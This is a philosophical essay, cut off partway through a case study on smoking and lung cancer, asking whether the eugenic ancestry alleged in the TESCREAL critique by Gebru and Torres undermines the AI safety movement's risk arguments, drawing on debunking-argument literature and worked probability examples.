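# Does the eugenic ancestry of a movement count against its arguments about AI risk?

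## The charge of eugenic descent and the reply that origins prove nothing

AI safety is the research and policy movement concerned with advanced artificial intelligence that could be misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), misused, or impossible to control. Many people in it regard such AI as an existential risk, one that threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Two of the movement's best-known critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, object that the ideas behind the pursuit of advanced AI, and behind much of the fear of it, descend from eugenics, the programme of improving a population's heredity by influencing who has children or which traits those children inherit. Defenders usually answer that this objection commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of deciding whether a claim is true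 from its origin alone.

Gebru works in AI ethics, a neighbouring movement concerned with harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. The two movements compete for money and lawmakers' attention, so the quarrel about ancestry is also about which problems should take priority.

### From Galton to TESCREAL

Francis Galton popularised the idea of eugenics in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) and coined the word in 1883. Torres's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, published in Truthdig, distinguishes two branches. Positive eugenics encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, and in early twentieth-century America it took the form of "better baby" and "fitter family" contests. Negative eugenics tried to stop people whom eugenicists called "feeble-minded" or "defective" from having children. Indiana passed the first sterilisation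 law in 1907, as Rebecca Sear noted in a British Academy podcast. California sterilised some 20,000 people between 1909 and the 1970s. The Nazis studied California's programme and then forcibly sterilised more than 400,000 people, according to Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*.

Gebru and Torres continue this history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes two waves of eugenics. The first wave, Galton's, worked by influencing who had children, so any change took generations. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change human traits within a single generation.

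Julian Huxley, a biologist who presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, links the waves. In the 1950s he advocated "transhumanism", the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. An organised transhumanist movement, the Extropians, formed around 1990 and ran an email list. Nick Bostrom, later an Oxford philosopher, posted to the list, and in the early 2000s he published the articles that brought existential risk to wider attention. By Torres's account, some effective altruists came across Bostrom's estimates of how many people the future might hold towards the end of that decade, and this led to longtermism. Torres identified as a longtermist until about 2019.

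TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan briefly defines the less familiar terms in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk that is mostly hostile to the label. Extropians want humanity to settle space and to create or become many kinds of "posthuman" minds, and cosmism is nearly a synonym. Singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence in the medium term. Rationalism here refers to a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to make better decisions and reach truer beliefs, and is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes. Effective altruists use reason and evidence to look for ways to do the most good. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in deciding what to do, or, in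 the stronger version, the most important one.

Torres originally gave four reasons for treating the seven movements as one thing, which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog lists and rejects in a 2023 essay, *Against TESCREALISM*: the movements came out of the eugenics tradition, their memberships overlap, they are all techno-utopian, and they are all influential in AI. The published paper has a slightly different list. It merges ancestry and overlapping membership into one item, replaces techno-utopianism with "eschatology" (an expectation of either paradise or doom), and adds discriminatory attitudes as a separate item. But if prejudice is part of what defines the bundle, then finding prejudice in it is no longer much of a discovery, and a member of one of the seven movements who lacks the prejudice becomes hard to classify.

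### Descent, continuity and present harm

Gebru and Torres make three separate claims in their paper's abstract. The first is a claim of descent, that the values motivating much of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do more or less any intellectual task, are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition". The second is a claim of continuity, that the attitudes of that tradition persist and racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". The third is that the movement builds systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of safety helps it escape accountability.

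The paper connects these claims with the phrases "as a result" and "resulting in", so they appear to form one causal chain, but each link needs its own evidence. A movement can outgrow its founders' prejudices, and a group with no eugenic ancestry can be full of prejudice that its members picked up elsewhere. Documenting a movement's eugenic ancestry therefore does not show that the prejudice persisted, and showing that it persisted would not establish that any particular product does harm.

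The claims about harm depend least on history. Jaiswal counts four. The first is that a system meant for every purpose has no defined use against which anyone could test it. The second is that very large models do heavy environmental damage, and their makers are less likely to document or understand datasets of the size such models need. The third is that describing software as if it were a person lets companies avoid blame for exploitative and deceptive practices. The fourth is that firms racing towards AGI can call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they release unsafe products. An engineer could accept all four claims without having heard of Galton, and most of these problems would remain even if the people who began the race to AGI had had no intellectual ties to eugenics. At most, the history explains why people want such systems.

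The paper's target is the movement to *build* AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper by asking how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. AI safety overlaps with that movement but also contains its fiercest opponents. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky thinks nobody could, on present understanding, build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, and that he wants AI research paused indefinitely. Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one. Since both want a halt, it is odd to hold Yudkowsky responsible for the AGI race and not Torres.

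Gebru and Torres answer that utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a series Torres curated, likewise presents AI "boosters and doomers" as having common origins. An October 2025 article by Torres goes further. Truthdig introduces it with the claim that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares "hide their radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern about AI safety.

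How much of the charge applies to AI safety depends on the claim. The claim of descent applies fairly well, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky shaped AI safety early and both came to it through transhumanism. The claim of continuity applies only insofar as the people cited are in AI safety. The claim about the harms of building AGI applies to safety researchers who work for the companies building it, and perhaps to anyone whose warnings make the technology look more impressive than it is. It doesn't apply in any obvious way to someone campaigning to stop AGI from being built.

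### The Bostrom email and the rest of the evidence for continuity

Most of the public argument about continuity has focused on one email. In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student at the London School of Economics, wrote to the Extropians' list in a thread about offensive styles of communication. Torres reproduces the text, with a racial slur removed, in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (January 2023). Bostrom stated that black people are less intelligent than white people, and added that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He said that he meant a difference in average IQ, that he might be wrong about the facts, and that he neither disliked black people nor thought it fair to treat them badly. He expected most people to hear the sentence as plain hatred, which he spelled out using the slur. He concluded that he and many others on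 the list would appreciate such bluntness, but outsiders might not.

This shows that Bostrom, a founder of the study of existential risk, believed at 23 something about race and intelligence that first-wave eugenicists also believed, and that he expected transhumanists to receive it well. Torres notes that some on the list objected. We can't conclude from this what Bostrom believed at 30 or 50. Torres also reads somewhat more into the quoted passage than it says, equating it with the position of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), whom the article describes as holding that black people are less intelligent for genetic reasons. Bostrom wrote about averages and gave no cause. He also wrote nothing in the passage about AI or who should have children.

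On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published the message himself in *Apology for an Old Email*, because he had heard that somebody was searching the list's archive. He called it disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and said he had apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and healthcare sometimes leads to disparities in cognitive capacity. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise, and that he would leave the question to others. He said he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but that he favours wide parental choice over genetic screening and selection, including some uses that would count as enhancement rather than therapy.

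Torres found it "difficult to avoid the conclusion" that Bostrom still holds the belief, because the apology never takes it back. This inference rests on an omission from a defensive document whose author was expecting a smear campaign, so it isn't enough on its own to prove the charge. It does have some weight, because if Bostrom had come to think the 1996 claim false, he had every reason in January 2023 to write one sentence saying so.

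The passage on parental choice is more relevant to eugenics than the email is. Bostrom holds that view openly and has published papers defending it, so if "second-wave eugenics" means favouring the voluntary genetic enhancement of children, he favours at least some of it. Whether this should be called eugenics is disputed. Sear defines eugenics as a coercive ideology in which people in power decide whose reproduction is desirable, a definition that excludes parents choosing for themselves. Torres argues that the old and new kinds are not so different in practice.

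Effective altruists and others disagreed about the apology. Anders Sandberg, a long-time collaborator, wrote that the email did not match the Bostrom he had known for 25 years. Gebru thought the apology and Sandberg's defence were worse than the email, because the two men had prepared them for publicity. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Habiba Banu wrote in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* that the email was as offensive in the 1990s as it is now and that the apology was "defensively couched". A commenter there replied that Bostrom had no duty to lie about how he read ambiguous evidence. A pseudonymous member, titotal, asked in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* why an apology included a digression on eugenics. Oxford University investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere,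 according to findings he excerpts on the same page as the apology. These reactions are mixed evidence about the wider community, since prominent members publicly condemned the email within days but other members thought there was little to condemn.

Torres's article has a good deal more in it than Bostrom. Some of the further evidence concerns what people believe:

- Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intellectually talented people will have more children, among existential risks in 2002, and he and Sandberg returned to the correlation between IQ and fertility in a 2017 chapter, citing papers from the 1970s and 1980s.
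- Scott Alexander, a widely read rationalist blogger, wrote in a leaked email that "human biodiversity", the thesis that groups differ in traits like intelligence for genetic reasons, was "probably partially correct".
- Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu drew on *The Bell Curve* for the links between IQ and poverty, crime and dropping out of school.

Other items concern tone or whom people were willing to associate with. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, accepted an endorsement for his book from Sam Harris, who had promoted Murray on his podcast. Yudkowsky once sketched a eugenics programme in answer to a question, though Torres concedes that this was a fictional exercise. The earlier items bear more directly on continuity with eugenics, although someone can agree that a trait is heritable without wanting to control who reproduces.

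The movement has disavowed the old eugenics programmes, though Torres, who quotes these disavowals, doesn't believe them. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, condemns the programmes' coercion and rejects their "racialist and classist assumptions".

The quotations offered as evidence can't show that these views are "widespread", because that is a claim about frequency. Nobody in this exchange has counted how many people in AI safety hold them, or compared the rate with that among economists or philosophers at the same universities. Torres grants that not every effective altruist or longtermist shares the views, but argues more narrowly that influential and respected members have expressed, promoted or at least tolerated them. The documents support this for several people named in the article, but less well for AI safety in general, where many people have no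 connection with any of these men beyond having read them.

### The replies

*Against TESCREALISM* makes two objections without distinguishing them. One is that eugenic descent would not matter. The essay argues that ancestry does not spread from movement to movement like a virus, and that a person whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist isn't thereby a eugenicist. The same reasoning could be used to discredit democracy by grouping it with fascism and communism as forms of "Demotism". The essay also describes John Rawls as a supporter of eugenics, yet his theory of justice has not been rejected for that reason.

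An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. If someone argues that the warning about AI is false because it came from a movement with eugenic ancestors, the argument is invalid, because AI could be dangerous even if the movement has that ancestry. Adding the premise that everything such movements assert is false would make the argument valid but still unsound, because that premise is plainly false. Galton, who founded eugenics, also did pioneering work on fingerprints, and he was right that they differ from person to person.

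The reply succeeds so far, but showing that a bad argument against AI risk fails doesn't show that AI is risky. The abstract by Gebru and Torres also doesn't contain the bad argument. Their thesis is about a "normative framework", that is, what the people building AGI value and why they want it. A genealogical critique uses the history of an idea to question the idea or its present use, and it need not conclude that the idea is false. The fallacy charge fits better against slogans, such as Torres's description of longtermism as "eugenics on steroids", when someone offers them as a reason to stop listening.

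The essay also objects that effective altruism, at least, does not descend from eugenics. It traces the movement to MacAskill, Toby Ord and, further back, Peter Singer, and says none of them is a eugenicist. Torres disputes this about Singer, citing a 1985 book in which Singer and a co-author argued for killing some infants with severe disabilities. Disabled people have strong reasons to object to that position, but it concerns which infants should live, and it counts as eugenics only if the word is stretched beyond heredity. Torres's own primer supports the essay's objection. It derives effective altruism from Singer's 1972 article on famine and from a search in the 2000s for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, and it brings in eugenics only when effective altruists discover Bostrom. That looks more like two movements meeting than one descending from the other.

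The earlier links are open to question too. Huxley promoted the word "transhumanism" some three decades before an organised movement took it up, and people can adopt a word without adopting its author's politics. Torres notes that Huxley himself came to think in the 1930s that eugenicists should reject racism. Torres also compares Huxley's hope that humanity would fulfil its "real destiny" with Ord's that it will fulfil its potential. The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that Ord got the idea from Huxley. Another Forum post, *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but accepts as more reasonable the worry that some longtermist proposals could worsen inequality. AI safety still belongs to the lineage despite the disputed roots of effective altruism, because the field got so much directly from Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

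Ozy Brennan concedes more to the label than most of its opponents do. Brennan observes that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about nearly everything to do with AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will get strange quickly, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. An outsider needs to know about those assumptions to follow the argument, just as a medieval peasant would need to understand liberal democracy to make sense of Republicans and Democrats. But Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to treat everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all the rest, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

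Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is factual. Someone who believes AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This seems to me too simple as a general rule, because two people with the same forecast can still disagree about how much weight to give people not yet born relative to workers whom AI companies exploit today. But Brennan is right about people who think the danger is near and likely. Their own lives would be at stake, so they don't need to appeal to distant posthuman descendants to justify their concern.

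James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object from the left, as futurists who share some of the criticisms of these ideologies and of Silicon Valley's elites. In 2023 they argued that the bundle is a conspiracy analysis, in which a cabal of rich men promotes a toxic set of ideas, and that such analysis always misleads. The charge seems overdone as a description of the First Monday paper. Gebru and Torres work largely from published statements and traceable donations, and they acknowledge that people building AGI may not notice how close they are to the bundle, which would hardly make it a conspiracy. The objection applies better to talk of a hidden agenda, of the kind that introduced the October 2025 article.

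We can address the philosophical question without settling how much influence Huxley had. Suppose that Gebru and Torres are right about every step of the lineage. The ancestry might then bear on truth, by giving people a reason to doubt that advanced AI could escape human control. It might bear on values, if the old ranking of lives survives in what longtermists count as a good future or a catastrophe. Or it might bear on priorities, by helping to explain why extinction attracts research money and legislation that are also needed to address discrimination and exploitation. Does it bear on all three, or only some of them?

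## When the origin of a belief is evidence against it

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term "genetic fallacy" to the 1920s or 1930s and cites a 1934 textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel for its original meaning, which was confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery (how someone came to think of a claim) from the context of justification (the reasons for accepting it). Philosophers have widely accepted the distinction since, according to Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, and traditionally a person who confuses the two contexts commits the genetic fallacy.

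Klement gives the example of a politician who supports gun control only because she would otherwise lose her seat. She may still be right about gun control, and a politician who supports it even though she loses campaign donations may be wrong about it, even if her position is brave.

Klement notes that some textbooks define the genetic fallacy as condemning a belief for its source, but then explain that a belief's source is irrelevant. If the source were irrelevant, it would be just as wrong to praise a belief for it. People who worry about AI often point out that eminent computer scientists share the worry, or cite surveys of AI researchers. Those are also arguments from origin, so anyone who rules out all reasoning about where beliefs come from has to give them up.

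Klement doesn't rule out that a belief's origin can be evidence against it. If a belief came from a reliable process, one that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones, then it is probably true. Looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight is such a process. It is harder to argue from a belief's origin that the belief is false. Wishful thinking is unreliable, and so is a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, but tracing a belief to one of these shows only that the process could as easily have produced a false belief as a true one. To infer that the belief is false, a critic needs an "anti-reliable" process, one that yields false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks these are rare, and suggests as examples a teenager determined to believe the opposite of everything her parents believe and an astrologer who makes very detailed predictions. Jong and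 Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, consider arguments against belief in God that posit a similar mechanism that tracks falsehood.

An account of a belief's origins can also be a fair reply to an argument for that belief. Often nobody knows exactly how a belief arose, and its defenders reason from the best explanation. They argue that many able people believe it, probably because they found out that it was true, so it probably is true. Klement points out that a critic may answer by offering a better explanation, such as pressure to conform. This takes away the defenders' argument, though it doesn't show that the belief is false. So when a defender of AI safety cites the number of clever people who are worried, it is relevant for a critic to bring up the movement's history.

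Reasoning from origins is routine in law. The legal scholar Barzun argues that historical origins are properly relevant under at least three models of legal reasoning, including reasoning by authority. A statute, for example, binds people partly because of who enacted it. But nobody has the authority to make a forecast about AI true, so the source of a forecast matters only as far as it helps us judge whether the forecast is accurate.

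### How a debunking argument works

A debunking argument tries to show that people would hold a belief whether or not it were true, so that their holding it is no evidence for it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The causal premise: some process X explains why a person believes a claim.
2. The epistemic premise: X is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth.
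3. The conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

Kahane's simplest case is someone whose belief was decided by a coin flip. The belief may be true, but once she learns how she came to hold it, she can't reasonably keep it. Philosophers call such a discovery an undermining defeater, because it removes the reason for a belief without giving a reason to believe the opposite.

The causal premise requires more than an off-track cause, because every belief has one somewhere in its history. Had Einstein been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, and that is no objection to relativity. Kahane therefore requires the off-track process to explain the belief so fully that no truth-tracking process helps explain it. He considers a medical speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease started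 Marx thinking about alienation, he might have gone on to find good reasons for his views, and those reasons might have sustained them. Kahane calls this post hoc justification. In post hoc rationalisation, by contrast, the bias that produced the belief also shapes the reasons the person gives for it.

Evidence that Bostrom came to AI through transhumanism shows only how he arrived at the subject. To debunk his belief about AI risk, a critic would also have to show that nothing he later learned about AI explains it. This is hard to show of Bostrom, who has published his reasons, and harder still to show of readers who share his belief but have never heard of the Extropians.

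Kahane agrees with defenders who would say we should ignore biography and look at the reasons, where there are reasons to look at, but he thinks that in ethics they eventually run out and people rely on intuition. Nobody can inspect the evidence for a bare intuition, so its history matters more. Debunking is therefore a bigger threat to judgements about how much a future life is worth than to claims about how trained AI systems behave, which people can test. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe fall in between. Forecasters give reasons for them, but getting from those reasons to a figure such as 10% is mostly judgement, and a reader who adopts the figure is trusting the forecaster's judgement.

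Philosophers disagree about what "off track" means. Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2025), in *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked*, compares several tests. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false. It is *safe* if the person could not easily have come to believe the opposite by a similar method. Nader Shoaibi, whom Stamatiadis-Bréhier is answering, imagines somebody born into a community that reveres a neo-Nazi leader. Her beliefs may be safe, because trusting the people around her would hardly have led her to believe anything else, but they aren't sensitive, because she would hold them even if they were false. Stamatiadis-Bréhier prefers another test, on which a belief is debunked when the facts don't explain it in the right way.

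When a movement has a strong shared outlook, it is useful to ask whether its members would have raised the same alarm about AI if AI were harmless. Safety seems the wrong test of their belief, since a sufficiently closed community will pass it.

### The same argument in odds

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that some technology will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. To take account of new evidence, she multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A forecaster she trusts gives warnings in 80% of the cases where a danger is real and in 20% of the cases where it isn't, so a warning is four times as likely if the danger is real. When this forecaster warns of a catastrophe, the reader's odds become 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%.

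Now the reader learns that the forecaster would have given this warning regardless. The warning is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so she should multiply her odds by 1 instead of 4, which returns her estimate to 5%. It doesn't go any lower, because losing a reason to believe the claim doesn't give her a reason to disbelieve it. The warning would lower her estimate below 5% only if the forecaster were more likely to warn when the claim is false than when it is true. If a warning were four times as likely when the claim is false, her odds would fall to 1 to 76, a little over 1%.

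The detailed predictions of Klement's astrologer are nearly all false, but detailed predictions are improbable to begin with, and an astrologer making one doesn't make it less probable. Similarly, somebody who warns of every danger will be wrong about 95% of the dangers that have a 5% chance, but her warnings don't change the odds. A critic who says that prophecies of doom nearly always fail gives a reason to start from a low probability. That may be a good argument, but it has nothing to do with the prophets' intellectual ancestors.

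In practice the reader will often only suspect that the forecaster is biased. Suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that the forecaster always warns, and that otherwise the forecaster is as good as they first seemed. A warning is then 90% likely if the danger is real (the average of 80% and 100%) and 60% likely if it isn't (the average of 20% and 100%). It favours the claim by only 1.5 to 1, and the estimate comes to about 7%, so an unproven suspicion has removed most of the warning's value. The estimate is well below the midpoint between 5% and 17% because hearing a warning makes it more likely that the forecaster always warns.

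A second forecaster, equally good and independent of the first, would raise the odds from 4:19 (about 17%) to 16:19 (about 46%). If the second merely copies the first, the estimate stays at 17%. Checking for such copying may be the best use of a movement's history in judging whether its claims are true. Without any evidence of prejudice, a historian can show that many people took their worry from the same few books, and so that there are fewer independent witnesses than there seemed to be. AI safety took a great deal from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so agreement among its members is weaker evidence than a headcount suggests. It's still some evidence if they examined the arguments and would have rejected bad ones.

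Debunking the forecaster does not weaken evidence that the reader can check for herself. Suppose the reader starts at 5%, and an experiment that doesn't depend on the forecaster favours the claim by 3 to 1. With a good forecaster's opinion added, the odds are 12 to 19, or about 39%. If that opinion turns out to be worthless, the odds fall to 3 to 19, or about 14%, and nothing in the forecaster's past can lower them further. But a reader who got the 5% from the same forecaster, or from the forecaster's friends, has to work out what she would have thought without them.

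### Every belief has a history

People who attack AI safety for its ancestry learned their own views from teachers, colleagues and political allies. If having a history discredits a belief, it discredits theirs too. Kahane raises this problem about Peter Singer, who suggests that people may think as they do about abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated their society for two thousand years. Nietzsche, as Kahane reads him, would have seen Singer's own utilitarianism as a leftover of Christianity. Kahane says a debunker should at least check that a similar influence didn't produce the view she is arguing for.

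Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, proposes a way to tell harmful influences on belief from harmless ones. Her main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction (roughly, between sentences true by their meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is), while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. But irrelevant influences are everywhere, and if each of them made a belief irrational, hardly any beliefs would be rational.

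Ronald Dworkin thought that someone in Cohen's position needn't worry if the reasons for the belief are good, and can count it as luck that their upbringing led them to it. Vavova thinks this can't be right in general, because someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it. Roger White argued that such discoveries trouble us only because they reveal disagreement. If White is right, a genealogy of AI safety adds very little, because everyone already knows that able people disagree about AI. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody into the same belief, the absence of dissent wouldn't make it any more trustworthy. Her reply seems correct, but it helps the critic only if the critic can point to something in the history that distorts judgement.

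Vavova separates the mere possibility of error from evidence that error is probable. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data compelling. The experimenters then tell her that for half the participants, the video contained subliminal cues that primed them to read the data that way. There is now about an even chance that she misread it, so she should become less confident. Like anyone, an experimenter might also have been primed at some time, but without a particular reason to think so, she needn't change her mind. Vavova's principle is that people should revise their confidence in a claim to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the disputed claim or on the arguments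 for it.

This answers the general symmetry objection. All beliefs have histories, so having one can't be evidence against any particular belief, and a debunker must show that this history is likely to have led people wrong. The requirement of independence applies to both sides. A believer can't excuse her movement's past by assuming that AI really is dangerous and the transhumanists were lucky to notice early, and a critic can't conclude that the movement's history misled it by assuming that the danger is a fantasy.

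Eugenic descent is weak evidence by this standard. Eugenicists were wrong about heredity and about the worth of other people, but it's hard to see why those errors should make their intellectual descendants overestimate the difficulty of controlling a machine. A reader of Bostrom's 1996 email may trust him less about race but learn little about his judgement of software. Gebru and Torres also attribute to the movement an expectation of paradise or doom, which is a better basis for a debunking argument, because people who have long expected an apocalypse might well raise the alarm whatever the evidence. That argument wouldn't depend on the movement's eugenic ancestry, and it would need support, for example from a record of forecasts that stayed the same while the evidence about AI changed.

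Sometimes the symmetry ought to make everyone less confident. Vavova thinks Cohen probably had reason to worry, because he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good at philosophy and their graduates couldn't both be right about the distinction. Similarly, two equally able students might join an AI safety group and an AI ethics laboratory, and each might come to agree with her colleagues. If each accepts that the other's colleagues judge these questions about as well as her own, both should be less confident. A sceptic's denial can also lose its value as evidence. If a sceptic is four times as likely to deny the danger when AI is safe as when it is dangerous, the denial should lower the reader's estimate from 5% to a little over 1%. If it turns out that the sceptic would have denied the danger regardless, the estimate should go back up to 5%.

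### Unstated values and unasked questions

So far the dispute has been about facts, but an argument about how to spend research money relies on more than facts. Somebody might argue that AI could cause human extinction, and that research on preventing this should therefore come before research on discriminatory hiring software. That argument isn't valid without a further premise about how to weigh an uncertain future loss against a harm that people are suffering now, and perhaps another about how much people not yet born should count.

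The historian can help here without committing a fallacy. If she knows that Galton's movement ranked human lives by their supposed quality, she knows to look for such a ranking in the arguments of its descendants. But she has to find it in the arguments themselves, because the history doesn't justify reading it into them. If an argument does depend on ranking lives, readers can judge the ranking on its merits, and it no longer matters much who had the idea first.

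Debunking a value is harder than exposing it. Kahane observes that debunking arguments in ethics assume objectivism, the view that there are facts about value independent of anyone's attitudes. Without such facts, there would be no truth for our moral intuitions to miss. Someone who thinks that values come from what people ultimately care about can therefore ignore the debunker. A critic who has uncovered a ranking of lives in her argument is harder to ignore, because she may find that the ranking conflicts with what she cares about.

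Values may also enter judgements that look purely factual. Hicks explains in *Weaponizing Value Freedom in Defense of Race Science* (2024) that the value-free ideal forbids moral and political values from influencing the core stage of science, in which researchers gather evidence and evaluate hypotheses. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't meet this ideal. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may influence how much evidence scientists demand but may not replace evidence, so nobody may accept a hypothesis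 simply because they would like it to be true.

Hicks applies the same idea to research on supposed racial differences in intelligence, arguing that studies especially likely to have harmful consequences should meet a stricter standard of evidence. It's hard to say whether this rule means we should demand more or less evidence of AI risk, because a false alarm could divert money and legislation from people whom existing systems harm, while a missed danger could kill a great many people. Two researchers might agree that the risk is 5% and still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Their histories may explain why one of them dreads the missed danger and barely thinks about the false alarm.

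Helen Longino's work bears on the questions that researchers in a field fail to ask. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, which are hard to notice when everyone in a field shares them. In one of her examples, anthropologists who assumed that male hunting drove human evolution took chipped stones from early human sites for hunting tools, while others saw tools that women could have used to gather and prepare plants. Anthropologists who assume that male hunting was the driver have little reason to ask what the women were doing. Everything they say about hunting might be correct, and checking their claims one at a time wouldn't reveal what they had left out.

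A field that studies AI could have the same defect. Its researchers could be right about every risk they study and still neglect others because of who founded the field and what they cared about. Accusing a critic of the genetic fallacy doesn't answer this objection, since she isn't saying that any of the researchers' claims are false. But she has to examine what they study and show that something important is missing before she can use the field's history to explain the omission.

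Researchers who face such criticism sometimes reply that their critics have political values too. Hicks examines a reply of this kind by Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues, who defend research on racial differences, and finds it irrelevant. Showing that the critics have values doesn't show that the researchers have none, and it makes the critics hypocrites only if they had claimed that science should be free of values. AI safety researchers therefore can't dismiss Gebru and Torres's criticism by pointing out that the two have political values.

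### Judging a belief by what it does

Some philosophers doubt that genealogy was ever mainly about justification. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, describes "genealogical anxiety", the worry that learning the accidental origins of our ideas will cast doubt on them. She argues that treating critical genealogies as attacks on the justification of beliefs is less promising than it first seems. Shoaibi draws on her reading of Nietzsche, in which the real purpose of a genealogy is to reveal how power works and help people imagine a different world.

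In 2024 Shoaibi named histories of this sort "political genealogies" and applied them to conspiracy theories. A political genealogist asks what social conditions allow a belief to spread and what the belief does to the people who hold it. Shoaibi's example is that many Black and brown Americans were reluctant to be vaccinated in the first months of the COVID vaccines. Their distrust of official medicine isn't surprising after the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Shoaibi argues that the conspiracy theories took hold among people who were already likely to be oppressed, and then helped keep them oppressed.

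Stamatiadis-Bréhier likes political genealogy as a method but thinks it can't stand alone, because others can hijack it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and his anti-vaccine organisation promoted to Black Americans a film that warned of a repeat of what had happened "during the eugenics movement". The film's backers could agree with Shoaibi about the history of medical abuse. They disagreed about whether the film's theories were true, and if those theories were true, believing them would help people resist oppression. Stamatiadis-Bréhier concludes that somebody has to establish whether a belief is warranted before using a political genealogy to recommend doing anything about it.

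When Gebru and Torres say that talk of safety helps AI companies escape accountability, they too are judging a belief by its effects. Such talk would have little value if advanced AI couldn't escape human control. But if it could, the warning would be correct even if a company used it as an excuse, and people who stopped listening could suffer badly. This supports Stamatiadis-Bréhier, though his rule looks slightly too strict. A company that cites future dangers to avoid answering for present harms behaves badly even if the dangers are real, and a critic can show this from the company's conduct. But she has to look at the evidence about AI before she tells anyone to stop worrying about the dangers.

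## Smoking and lung cancer: eugenicists on both sides of a factual dispute

In the mid-twentieth century, doctors and statisticians argued about whether smoking causes lung cancer. A racial hygienist, as German eugenicists called themselves, ran the institute that produced some of the best early evidence that it does. Another eugenicist was the most eminent scientist to argue that nobody had proved it. We now know that smoking does cause lung cancer, so we can check how well judging each side by its ancestry would have worked.

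### The studies from Cologne and Jena

Franz Hermann Müller, a young doctor at a Cologne hospital and a member of the Nazi party, published the first controlled study of tobacco and lung cancer in 1939. Proctor (1999), in *The Nazi War on Cancer*, classes it as a case-control study, in which researchers compare the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Müller sent questionnaires to the relatives of patients who had died of lung cancer, asking how much the patient had smoked each day, whether they had ever stopped or cut down, and whether they had breathed polluted air for any length of time. He collected 96 cases, all confirmed at autopsy, and compared the 86 men among them with 86 healthy men of the same ages.

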